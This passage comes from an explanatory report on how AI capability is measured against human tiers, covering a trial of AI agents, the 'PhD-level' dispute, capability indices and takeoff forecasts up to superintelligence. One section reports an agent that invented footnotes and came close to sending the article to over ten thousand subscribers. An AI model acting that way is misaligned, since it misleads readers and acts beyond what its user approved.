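| Rebuild the website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
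| Write a newsletter article about a set of survey results | Too many small errors to be worth correcting | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to Epoch AI's website and the newsletter platform Substack | Main text copied to Substack, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The article shows how much context a colleague normally has. The researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data, links to earlier articles and about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some faults but introduced others, and the researcher preferred to start from scratch. Part of the problem was that the model didn't know enough about the researcher's preferences, which a human assistant would learn over several months.

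The copying task required no specialist knowledge, but a mistake could have been embarrassing. At one point the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with its invented footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. The researcher was watching and ready to intervene. An employer who trusts an assistant with such a job expects the assistant to know not to press that button.

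One person chose these tasks to be difficult and made little effort to improve the agents' performance, and stronger models have appeared since. But in Epoch AI's larger trial that November, six newer models also fell short of its standard for an employee.

The researcher does not expect to lose the job even when AI can do all three tasks, because the work will shift. If AI became better at preparing questions for a podcast, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the recording. People often discover such parts of a job only after automating the others, so anyone forecasting from today's task list is likely to predict job loss too early.

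In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Paleka (2025) makes a similar point about AI research. He writes that a large project contains "dark matter", work that doesn't fit neatly into any task category. He considers taste and the ability to come up with ideas the central difficulty, because nobody knows how to train AI systems for them. A developer can immediately reward a model for code that runs, but finding out whether an idea was good may take a long time.

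Responsibility also stays with people. The judge in Wyoming sanctioned the lawyers because they had a duty to check what they filed. Sühr and colleagues worry that describing AI in human terms could help companies shift the blame for failures onto their models. A company that calls its product an "expert" could at least say who will be responsible for the product's mistakes.

### The dispute over "PhD-level" AI

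OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed in 2025 that using GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". That September, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called such descriptions "nonsense", as Tangermann reported in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*. Hassabis granted that the systems had some PhD-level capabilities but said they were not generally capable, according to the news site Briefly's summary of the article.

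Hassabis also objected that current systems could not spot a pattern in one subject and apply it in another, as great scientists do. He said they could not keep learning either, as Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"* reports, and he thought truly general intelligence was still five to ten years away. Hassabis runs a competitor of OpenAI, so neither man was a neutral judge.

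Altman and Hassabis are partly talking about different things. Altman compared using GPT-5 to talking to an expert. Collins and Evans call the ability to talk about a field like an expert interactional expertise. Hassabis's first objection concerns contributions to a field, and universities award doctorates for original ones. A model could be excellent at discussing chemistry and still have nothing new to add to it. Scores on GPQA, the science test behind many "PhD-level" claims, don't show whether a model can make an original contribution, because every question already has a known answer.

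Altman's "anything" is the weakest part of his claim, since a single field in which GPT-5 performed badly would refute it. But Hassabis's demand for general ability is stricter than the standard for people with doctorates. A historian can be very bad at statistics and still hold a PhD. People do expect ordinary competence outside the speciality, such as noticing an obvious mistake or remembering what a colleague said yesterday.

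An uneven system may still do expert work where it is strong. Paleka argues that AI can speed up research considerably by writing code, checking for bugs and monitoring experiments while people supply the ideas. This is a good reason to use the system, but it only justifies a label that names the work, such as "PhD-level at answering chemistry questions". A user who hears only "PhD-level" can't tell where the system needs supervision.

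### Fields without an agreed top tier

Chess has an undisputed top tier because tournaments show who wins. The *Cambridge Handbook* introduction says that objective criteria like this exist in "some domains". Elsewhere, people often identify experts by credentials, years in the job or reputation among colleagues, none of which guarantees better results. *Deliberate practice and acquisition of expert performance* cites research in which psychotherapists with more advanced training and longer experience did not treat patients more successfully. In such a field, an AI system "at the level of a therapist with twenty years' experience" might be no better than one at the level of a newly qualified therapist.

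Another problem is that experts disagree with each other. GDPval's expert graders, for instance, often disagreed about whose work was better. If evaluators score an AI system by its agreement with experts, a system with better judgement than the experts will lose marks whenever it is right and they are wrong. Evaluators can identify a leading expert this way only if they already know whose judgement to trust.

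When outcomes arrive late, a correct answer exists but nobody knows it yet. Suppose an AI system and a panel of scientists each choose ten research projects, and it takes eight years to see which were worthwhile. By then, the developer will have replaced the system many times. Evaluators can use old decisions whose results are known, but the system may have read about them in training. They can also ask experts which choices look promising, as the NeurIPS authors did when they graded the AI agents' papers, but this measures the experts' current opinion. Approval from leading experts is therefore not enough to show that a system's research taste is at "leading-expert level".

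### Four ways to rate an uneven system

Even with good measurements of each ability, evaluators need a rule for turning uneven scores into a tier. The choice of rule can determine which of two systems ranks higher. The invented figures below are percentiles among working scientists in one field.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the literature | 99 | 60 |
| Programming | 95 | 60 |
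| Statistics | 90 | 60 |
| Writing | 80 | 60 |
| Choosing experiments | 30 | 60 |
| Keeping track of earlier results | 5 | 60 |

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest ability | 5 | 60 |
| Average | 66.5 | 60 |
| Share of abilities at the 50th percentile or above | 67% | 100% |
| Share of abilities at the 75th percentile or above | 67% | 0% |
| Value of the whole output | Needs a separate test | Needs a separate test |

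The weakest-ability rule suits a system that will work alone, because nobody will compensate for its weaknesses. But the rating depends on which abilities are listed. Adding a seventh ability can lower a system's rating and never raise it, so a long enough list would make any system, or any scientist, look incompetent. The rule also treats every weakness as equally serious. System A's poor memory might matter little if it kept good notes, but its poor choice of experiments could ruin a project.

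An average lets System A's knowledge of the literature make up for its weaker choice of experiments, which is reasonable only if someone else can choose them. The average also depends on the weights, which test designers may have set by accident. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. On these two subjects alone, a system that scored 90% in law and 50% in chemistry would average 84%, while one with the opposite scores would average 56%. Because percentiles are ordinal, the median, which is 85 for System A and 60 for System B, would be safer than the mean.

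The share of tasks is more useful for planning how to divide work between people and AI, because it shows how many tasks a manager could hand over. But it needs a cut-off, and in the table, moving the cut-off from the 50th to the 75th percentile reverses the order of the two systems. It also does not measure the work that joins the tasks.

Judging the whole output avoids the need for a list of abilities. The Epoch AI researcher did this by counting a task as done only if the result was good enough to use. This test comes closest to what people want when they hire an expert. But it is expensive to run, shows little about what went wrong, and doesn't work when outcomes are known only much later.

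The value of the output also depends on who checks it. Suppose a system writes 100 reports, of which 90 are worth $1,000 each and ten contain errors that cost the client $12,000 per report. Without review, the client loses $30,000. If a specialist reviews all 100 reports at $200 each and catches the ten bad ones, the client gains $70,000. Because supervision can turn a loss into a gain, a tier based on whole output has to state how much supervision it assumes.

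## How to put a size on the gap between two tiers

Tiers rank a leading expert above a median professional, but forecasters also need to know the size of the gap, which depends on the unit used to measure it. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI have thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. The table below shows the steps between these thresholds, and one further step, in three units.

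| Step | Percentile points | Standard deviations | Value of the work (median person = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th to 90th percentile | 40 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 90th to 99th | 9 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| 99th to 99.9th | 0.9 | 0.76 | 1.02 |

To convert a percentile into standard deviations, we find the point on a bell curve (the normal distribution) that has that share of people below it. The steps in the table are the differences between these points. The last column uses one group of forecasters' assumption about AI researchers, that each standard deviation of skill multiplies the value of a person's work by about 1.53. Under that assumption, the work of someone at the 99.9th percentile is worth 3.7 times the median worker's.

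The steps shrink in the first two columns and grow in the last. A system at the 99th percentile has covered 98% of the distance from the median to the 99.9th percentile when measured in percentile points, 75% in standard deviations and 62% in value. A company could truthfully describe the same system as almost at the top or as less than two thirds of the way there, depending on which unit it used.

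### If skill does not follow a bell curve

The second column is correct only if skill is normally distributed. If programmers' output instead follows an exponential distribution, in which many people produce little and a few produce a great deal, the 90th percentile is 1.61 standard deviations above the median, and the 99th is another 2.30 above that. Someone who knew only the programmers' ranks and assumed a normal distribution would calculate gaps of 1.28 and 1.05, and wrongly conclude that the second gap was smaller.

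"Standard deviations above the median" can mean either a distance calculated from people's actual scores or a rank converted into the distance it would have on a bell curve. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers AI forecasts, objected to the second use. If runners average 5 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1, the reader pointed out, nine standard deviations above average is 14 metres per second, regardless of anyone's rank. Another reader replied that a scale can be defined using standard deviations without literally consisting of them.

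The reply is fair, but the difference matters above the human range. Fourteen metres per second is a definite speed, even though no human can run that fast. Contract drafting has no such unit, so nobody knows what drafting nine standard deviations above the median would look like.

### One scale for many tests

Item response theory, the method from educational testing, tries to supply the missing unit. Its simplest form uses only the test taker's skill, s, and the question's difficulty, d. A common version adds a slope, a, and gives the probability of a correct answer as

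p = σ(a × (s − d))

The slope shows how sharply the question separates stronger test takers from weaker ones, and σ is again the logistic function. With a slope of 1, each extra unit of skill adds 1 to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. If the chance of success starts at 50%, one-unit steps in skill raise it to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so going from 95% to 98% takes as much extra skill as going from 50% to 73%.

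Because skill and difficulty share one scale, we can compare test takers who never took the same test. Epoch AI uses this property in its index of model capabilities. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Each rating depends on the other, but a computer can solve for both sets of values at once if enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests.

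*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the research behind the index, calls this "stitching". The method treats a whole benchmark roughly as item response theory treats one question, with its own difficulty and slope. Here is an invented example in which both benchmarks have a slope of 1:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
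| Model B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Model C | Not tested | 50% | 4 |

Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it two units above that benchmark's difficulty, and 12% on the hard one, which puts it two units below. The benchmarks are therefore four units apart, and so are models A and C. Because only model B links the two benchmarks, a chance error in one of its scores would distort the whole scale. The real index used nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch.

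Actual scores do not lie exactly on the curve. Epoch AI estimates how much they scatter around it on each benchmark, using a distribution that narrows near 0% and 100% because scores cannot go past those limits. If scores typically vary by 5 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, they vary by 3 points around 90% and 1 point around 99%.

#### What a point means

The raw scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI stretches and shifts it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. A score of 160 means nothing on its own, but Epoch AI says a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

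Other quantities need not rise evenly with the index. When Epoch AI launched it, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. GPT-4 scores about 126, so by this rule the time horizon grew about 27-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR first measured 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a 34-fold increase. The two figures are reasonably close, although Epoch AI presumably derived the rule from much the same data.

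Small differences in the index are not reliable. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9). GPT-4's range is more than nine points wide, almost half the distance between the two anchor models. The anchors have no range because their scores are fixed by definition, so all the uncertainty appears in the other models' scores.

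#### Why the index has no professional tiers

The index compares AI models with each other, so it has no score for an intern or a leading expert. Evaluators could add one by giving a group of professionals the same benchmarks. If chemists averaged 70% on a test, their position would be 0.85 units above the test's difficulty on a scale like the one in the example.

But different tests might give very different positions for the same people. Suppose the chemists score 70% on a science exam and 98% on a set of visual puzzles, while an AI system scores 85% and 40%. With equal slopes, the system is 0.9 units above the chemists on the exam and 4.3 units below them on the puzzles. No single distance between the chemists and the system fits both results. The index works well for AI models to the extent that models better at one benchmark tend to be better at the others. This doesn't hold between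 people and an AI system that beats them on some tests and falls far behind on others. A separate scale for each kind of work would reduce this problem but need many more human test takers.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, builds human tiers into its scale from the start. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts how AI will automate AI research. It has four main milestones:

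| Milestone | Short definition | Stricter definition in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replaces the whole coding staff of a leading AI project | Working alone on 5% of the project's computing power, it is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Makes all the project's human researchers obsolete | It also matches the research taste the project would have if every researcher were as skilled as the best one |
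| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs |
| Superintelligence | Far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do those jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

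Research taste is skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Between the second and fourth milestones, the model also includes a superintelligent AI researcher, which is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median researcher.

The stricter definitions don't always match the short ones. To automate an ordinary remote job, a system needs only the ability of someone who holds it, so it might automate 95% of jobs without outperforming the top experts in most of them. One reader compared "virtually all" tasks to a spaceship that travels at "almost" the speed of light, where 99% is much harder than 98%. One description of the automated coder is the point at which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Another reader objected that no company faces that choice,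 and that "would rather" could describe anything from a painful loss to a saving. AI Futures Project acknowledged these faults in the coder milestone but had found nothing better.

#### How far away superintelligence is

The yardstick for the highest tiers is the gap between the median and the best professional. The model measures it by rank:

1. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the real group, as if there were many parallel Earths.
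2. Find the percentile that the AI system would have among them.
3. Convert the percentile into standard deviations, s, using the bell curve.

A system reaches the superintelligent tier when

s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × (s(best human) − s(median human))

The median is zero by definition. If the best human is one in a thousand, at 3.1 standard deviations, the right-hand side is 6.2 and the system has to reach 9.3. On a bell curve, about one person in 10²⁰ is that far above the median. Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so it would take about a billion imaginary parallel Earths to expect one such person.

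The result also depends on the size of the group. The best of 100 people is about 2.3 standard deviations above the median, which puts superintelligence at 7.0. The best of a million is about 4.8 above, which puts it at 14.3. A leading AI company might employ about a thousand researchers, the best of whom would be about 3.1 above, so 9.3 is a sensible figure for the superintelligent AI researcher. For general superintelligence, the project tries to standardise the group by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance exam, had trained for the profession. The best human in a group that large would be well above 3.1.

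*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research for *AI 2027*, gives the project's earlier, slightly different definition. It measures skill in doublings and requires the AI's lead over the best researcher to be two doublings larger than the best researcher's lead over the median. It treats this as equivalent to requiring the AI's lead to be twice the best researcher's lead on a logarithmic scale. The two are the same only if the best researcher is exactly four times as good as the median. If the best researcher were twice as good as the median, the AI would have to be eight times as good as the best researcher under the first version and four times as good under the second.

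#### From research taste to effective compute

The next step is to work out what AI developers would have to do to cross such a gap. The model measures their progress in effective compute, the amount of training computation that present-day methods would need to produce an equally capable AI system. If a developer uses ten times as much training computation and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises 30-fold.

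Two assumptions connect effective compute to taste. One is that each standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of a researcher's chosen experiments by the same factor, so that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each as the median researcher does. The other is that an AI system gains the same number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. Together they make taste a power of effective compute:

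taste ∝ (effective compute)^m

With the project's median parameters from December 2025, m is 0.248, so doubling effective compute improves taste by about 19%. From this figure and the 3.7, it is possible to express the same two gaps in three units:

| Gap | Standard deviations | Improvement in taste | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median to best researcher | 3.1 | 3.7-fold | About 200-fold |
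| Best to superintelligent AI researcher | 6.2 | 14-fold | About 38,000-fold |

The second gap is twice as large in standard deviations but nearly 200 times as large in effective compute. Both descriptions are correct under the model's assumptions.

Whether taste can drive accelerating progress depends on a second parameter, β, which describes how quickly further software improvements become harder to find. If taste is the only thing that improves, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. With the median value of 0.315 for β, each doubling takes about 20% longer, so progress slows.

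But the forecasters disagree about how fast taste improves. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo put the rate at 3.0 and Eli Lifland put it at 2.1. Multiplying m by the ratio of these two values lowers 1.2 to 0.93, so each doubling would take less time than the last. The compute gap between the median and the best researcher would shrink from about 200-fold to about 40-fold. The size of the gap and whether taste alone would make progress speed up or slow down therefore both depend on this uncertain rate.

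#### Measurements and guesses

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its model relies partly on intuition. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its August revision, gives the values that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead use. These values rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Quantity | Basis | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Measurement | 161 for the leading model, rising by 15 points a year |
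| Present speed-up of coding from AI | Trials, staff surveys and judgement | Between 1.04 and 4; Kokotajlo uses 2 |
| Taste of the best researcher relative to the median | Surveys and judgement | 4 to 4.35 |
| Rate at which AI taste improves | Inferred from AI's progress on other abilities | 2.3 to 3.0 |
| Coding speed-up that an automated coder would provide | Estimate from the model and judgement | 20 to 32 |
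| 80% time horizon of an automated coder | Guess | 1 year (Kokotajlo) or 125 years (Lifland), in April 2026 |
| Taste beyond the best human | Extrapolation | No data |

Measuring effective compute also depends on a capability test, because researchers must be able to tell when two models are equally capable to establish that, for example, a new training method is three times as efficient. The project now displays the Epoch index by default and assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a constant number of points.

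The enormous disagreement about time horizons in the table moved the forecast date of the automated coder by only 14 months. The model's median assumption is that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, so even a much higher threshold is reached soon after a lower one. In August the project added two other ways to locate the milestone: AI company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The project prefers uplift. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also favours uplift and suggests that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle such parameters. METR's model doesn't include research taste as a separate skill, so it forecasts when AI will automate research but not how fast progress will be afterwards.

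Uplift can be used to measure a gap in months. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo starts from an uplift of 2, puts the automated coder at 20 and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Moving the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The starting value matters more. The gap would take 44 months to close from 1.04, the bottom of the range from METR's trial, and 13 months from 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey. The trial probably understates the effect, because programmers who expected a lot from AI were less willing to take part, and people tend to overstate their own productivity when they report it.

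Researchers have started to measure taste directly. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from pairs of proposals for AI safety research, keeping only the pairs on which experienced researchers agreed. Human researchers picked the preferred proposal about 77% of the time, and the best model, Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. In contrast, in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited in the August update, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with verifiable outcomes. *TastyBench* uses a third criterion, how quickly a paper collects citations, which needs no expert judges but also rewards fashionable topics.

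The results may differ because the tests measure different things. Agreeing with researchers is different from correctly predicting which experiment will work. None of the three tests gives the ratio required for the model, which is how much more progress a lab makes per experiment when the best researcher chooses it.

### A gap between 20% and 100% of tasks

The Full Takeoff Model, an earlier forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson, measures the gap without using the human skill distribution. It divides AI research and other work into many tasks. Forecasters then estimate how much more effective compute an AI system needs to automate all of the tasks than to automate 20% of them.

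Suppose AI could automate 20% of the tasks after training with 10³⁰ units of effective compute and all of them with 10³⁴. The gap is a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, AI would cross the gap in four years. But AI that can do 20% of the tasks should already speed up research somewhat, and AI that can do 60% should speed it up more. Davidson's model includes this feedback, so AI crosses the gap in less time than the starting growth rate implies.

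The unit suits questions about the whole economy or a whole research programme, because it describes how quickly AI goes from a useful aid to a complete substitute. Its main weakness is that nobody can measure the gap until AI has crossed it. Forecasters can observe the lower end at best, and even that depends on how they divide and weight the tasks. Two tasks that are equally important in today's laboratory may differ greatly in difficulty, so progress from 20% to 60% is a poor guide to the compute needed for the last few per cent.

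### Gaps measured in years of human research

*AI 2027* measures the gap between two tiers by the time human researchers would need to close it without help from AI. Its timelines supplement covers the period before the superhuman coder, a system that matches the best human coder and is much faster and cheaper. One version of the forecast starts with the date AI would reach the ceiling of a research-engineering benchmark, then adds separate estimates of the time needed to overcome difficulties the benchmark leaves out, such as working in large codebases and without ready-made feedback.

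The takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland continues from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. It assumes researchers have no AI help and the supply of computing power does not grow.

| Gap | Human-only time, median estimate | 80% interval | Speed-up from AI, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, plus a 15% chance of no gap at all | 1.5 to 10 years | 5 and 25 |
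| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 and 250 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 and 2,000 |

Dividing the years of human work by the AI speed-up gives calendar time. If AI makes software research 25 times as fast at the start of the second gap and 250 times as fast at the end, 19 years of human research take about four months. This is why the forecast could put superintelligence about a year after the superhuman coder, even though getting there would take humans more than a century of work.

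Kokotajlo and Lifland give some reasoning for the first estimate. They see a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. They give a 25% chance that it would need only new training environments, which they estimate would take about two years of human work. In the remaining cases, developers would need much more computation or a scientific advance, either of which would take about five years. The interval for the last estimate runs from a little over two years to a million years, so the median of 95 years tells us hardly anything about the size of the gap.

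Adding up separate gaps also requires an assumption about how they overlap. Three gaps of 6, 8 and 10 months take 24 months if developers close them one after another, but only 10 if they work on all three at once. A better training method might shorten the total by closing several gaps together, while a gap missing from the list would lengthen it.

#### Criticism of the forecast

The blogger titotal argued in a long critique of the timelines supplement that very little evidence supported the model. He objected especially to the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. For example, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first (1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10). With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at one minute or one hour. Critics therefore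 complained that the model's answer barely depended on its best-measured quantity, the ability of current AI systems.

The forecasters replied that they would welcome more empirical validation, but could not get it while including every factor they considered highly relevant. They also argue for faster growth on theoretical grounds. If AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, which cannot happen under ordinary exponential growth. This is a good argument that the trend will eventually change, but it does not show when, or that each doubling will take 10% less time than the last.

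The forecasters themselves later found other faults in the timelines model. It had assumed, without their noticing, that software improvements would not get harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. With median settings, the old model predicted the superhuman coder for January 2027 and the new one for December 2031. The change came mostly from how they modelled AI's contribution to research, not from new evidence about AI. A forecast of this kind can therefore shift by five years while the tiers and the systems stay the same. In its August 2026 update, however, the group judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.

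### Labour acceleration

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, prefers to describe capability levels by how much AI speeds up the staff of an AI company. A "3x AI" is as useful to the company as having its employees work three times as fast. His baseline is the AI systems publicly available in January 2023. He assumes the company can spend as much on running the AI as on salaries and has perhaps six months to adapt its work.

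The multiple measures labour, not overall progress. A company whose staff works five times as fast still has to wait for experiments on the same number of computers, so its models will not improve five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, expected a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times as fast but software progress only five times as fast. Greenblatt chose labour because he wanted to measure the AI system itself, with as little influence as possible from a company's supply of chips.

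He stops using the multiple once AI makes human mental work obsolete. He defines that point as the arrival of top-human-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, works at least twice as fast and costs no more than five times as much. He later regretted not including a separate level for AI that can fully automate AI research, which would probably come earlier.

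A commenter found a serious problem with the definition. Developers use older models to help train reasoning models, by generating training data and evaluating answers. If a company had to do without these older models, doubling the speed of its employees might not make up for the loss. A fairly ordinary older model might therefore already count as a 2x AI by Greenblatt's definition, which he did not intend.

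Greenblatt answered that he meant only work that employees do or would typically do, and admitted that this made the definition less precise. The commenter then raised the opposite danger, that an AI system might be mediocre at employees' usual tasks but so good at mass-producing training environments that it set off very rapid progress while still below the 2x level. They ended up considering a combined rule, under which a system would qualify if it doubled the speed of ordinary labour or if overall progress became more than 1.5 times as fast. The second condition covers the case the commenter raised, but it again lets computing power affect the result, which Greenblatt had wanted to avoid.

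### Choosing a unit

Each unit requires different data and is useful for different decisions.

| Unit | What someone has to measure | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | Scores of a representative sample of the profession | Whether to use AI or hire a typical professional |
| Standard deviations | The same scores and the shape of their distribution | Where a system is unusually strong or weak |
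| Points on a capability index | Many models' scores on overlapping benchmarks, and professionals' scores if the index is to include tiers | Which model to use, and whether progress has changed pace |
| Effective compute | The training computation needed for each level with the same methods | How much computing power to buy or regulate |
| Human-only research time | Nothing directly, since the work has not happened yet | How to plan for automated AI research |
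| Labour acceleration | The speed of comparable teams with and without AI | When an AI company needs stronger safeguards |

An employer rarely needs anything beyond the first two rows. For example, a hospital can find out whether an AI system reads scans better than its median radiologist by giving both the same scans, without estimating the effective compute between them. A government that limits training runs can measure the computation they use, but it needs a forecast to relate that computation to professional ability.

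For tiers above the best human, the first two units have no data, and the others depend on extrapolation. Reporting such a gap as a range in a single unit would be more honest than converting it through several models to a precise date.

A company can measure labour acceleration during ordinary work, before AI reaches the next tier. The best evidence comes from trials in which some people work without AI, but these trials become harder to run as the speed-up grows, because the people who benefit most from AI are the least willing to give it up.

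## How long AI takes to pass from beginner to top-expert performance

The time AI takes to get from beginner to expert level partly determines how long employers and governments have to prepare for AI that outperforms leading experts. One argument that this time will be short is based on how similar human brains are to one another. The main evidence that it will be long comes from games such as chess, where AI took decades to get from beginner to champion. More recent tests, especially in mathematics, show much faster progress.

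### The dispute over the human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* that everyday life distorts people's idea of intelligence. People deal only with other people, so they imagine a scale that runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible future minds, Yudkowsky places the two men almost side by side. Their brains have the same parts and differ by a few minor genetic adjustments at most, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more in design. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a 2006 conference, he objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

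The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to AI development in a 2015 talk, excerpted in *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, a post by the Cambridge research centre CSER. He expects developers to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee's, and still more to reach the village idiot's. But "a few moments later", he says, "we are beyond Ed Witten", a leading physicist.

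The argument assumes that an engineer who can build one brain can soon build another with nearly the same design. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, rejects this assumption in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. In *The range of human intelligence*, the group explains that similar designs can perform very differently because each generation of people acquires new harmful mutations, some of which may impair the brain. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. As an extreme example, a brain-dead person's brain has much the same architecture as a healthy one, but an engineer who had copied it would not be close to building a healthy brain.

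This reply shows that the similarity of human brains doesn't mean AI will pass quickly from beginner to top-expert performance, but it doesn't show that AI will do so slowly. AI Impacts accepts that variation between people is weak evidence about the pace of AI progress.

The evidence on how much people differ is mixed. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. It also cites a round of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum post, argues that in many cognitive tasks the median practitioner is closer to a beginner than to the best. A commenter in the same discussion cites 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler, which found that the best and worst of 1,000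 people often differed only two- or threefold on abilities that have a natural unit, including physical ones such as running.

These findings can all be true, because scientific output depends on training, persistence and luck as well as ability. They don't establish whether Einstein was far above average in intelligence. He may have been only slightly more intelligent, with small differences having huge effects in physics, or vastly more intelligent, with proportionate effects. Without an independent unit of intelligence, these are two descriptions of the same facts. However, the time AI developers need to get from one level to the other can be measured, and for some skills it is on record.

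### AI Impacts' case studies

In 2020 AI Impacts published a series of case studies. For each task, the researchers looked for the dates when a machine first performed like a human beginner and when one first matched or passed the best human. The series includes studies of Go (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*), draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*) and the video game StarCraft (Korzekwa 2020).

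| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 years |

Some of the dates are debatable. For draughts, the top-expert date is 1994, when the program Chinook became champion after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook never beat him. The beginner date rests on a 1956 television demonstration of an earlier program and on reports that it impressed IBM's shareholders. AI Impacts calls these data somewhat unreliable, but an error of several years at either end would still leave about three decades between the two levels.

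#### Chess

Chess has the best scale of these games. The Elo system rates players by their results against each other, and the difference between two ratings, d, predicts the share of points the stronger player will win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points in their games. A beginner has a rating of about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

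AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the first complete chess program a rating of about 800 in 1957. In 2006, 49 years later, a program called Rybka reached 2902, above any human rating before or since. The crossing took 40 years if it ended at the better-known date of 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though winning one match doesn't prove that a machine is stronger overall.

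From 1957 to 2006, the top chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year on average. At that pace, they would have needed 16 years to go from average player to professional and another 16 to reach Carlsen's record. The best program in July 2020 was rated 3558, which means machines gained about 47 points a year after passing the best humans. Averages over such long periods hide a lot of variation, and the ratings of people and machines come from separate lists. Still, these figures give no sign that progress sped up or slowed down much at the top of the human range.

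The 1957 rating comes from a diagram without a stated source, and another unsourced article gives a machine a rating above 1000 in about 1950. Changing the starting rating by 200 points would change the time from beginner to top-expert performance by about five years.

Chess followed the opposite pattern to the one Bostrom described. The first complete program already played like a beginner, and the long wait was for top-expert play. But Bostrom was talking about general intelligence, whereas programmers gave the chess program the rules and the moves it could consider, so it never had to learn the game's basic concepts or its goal. The chess record is therefore good evidence against a quick rise from beginner to top expert in a single skill that programmers can specify, but much weaker evidence about a general system that learns many skills at once.

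#### Go

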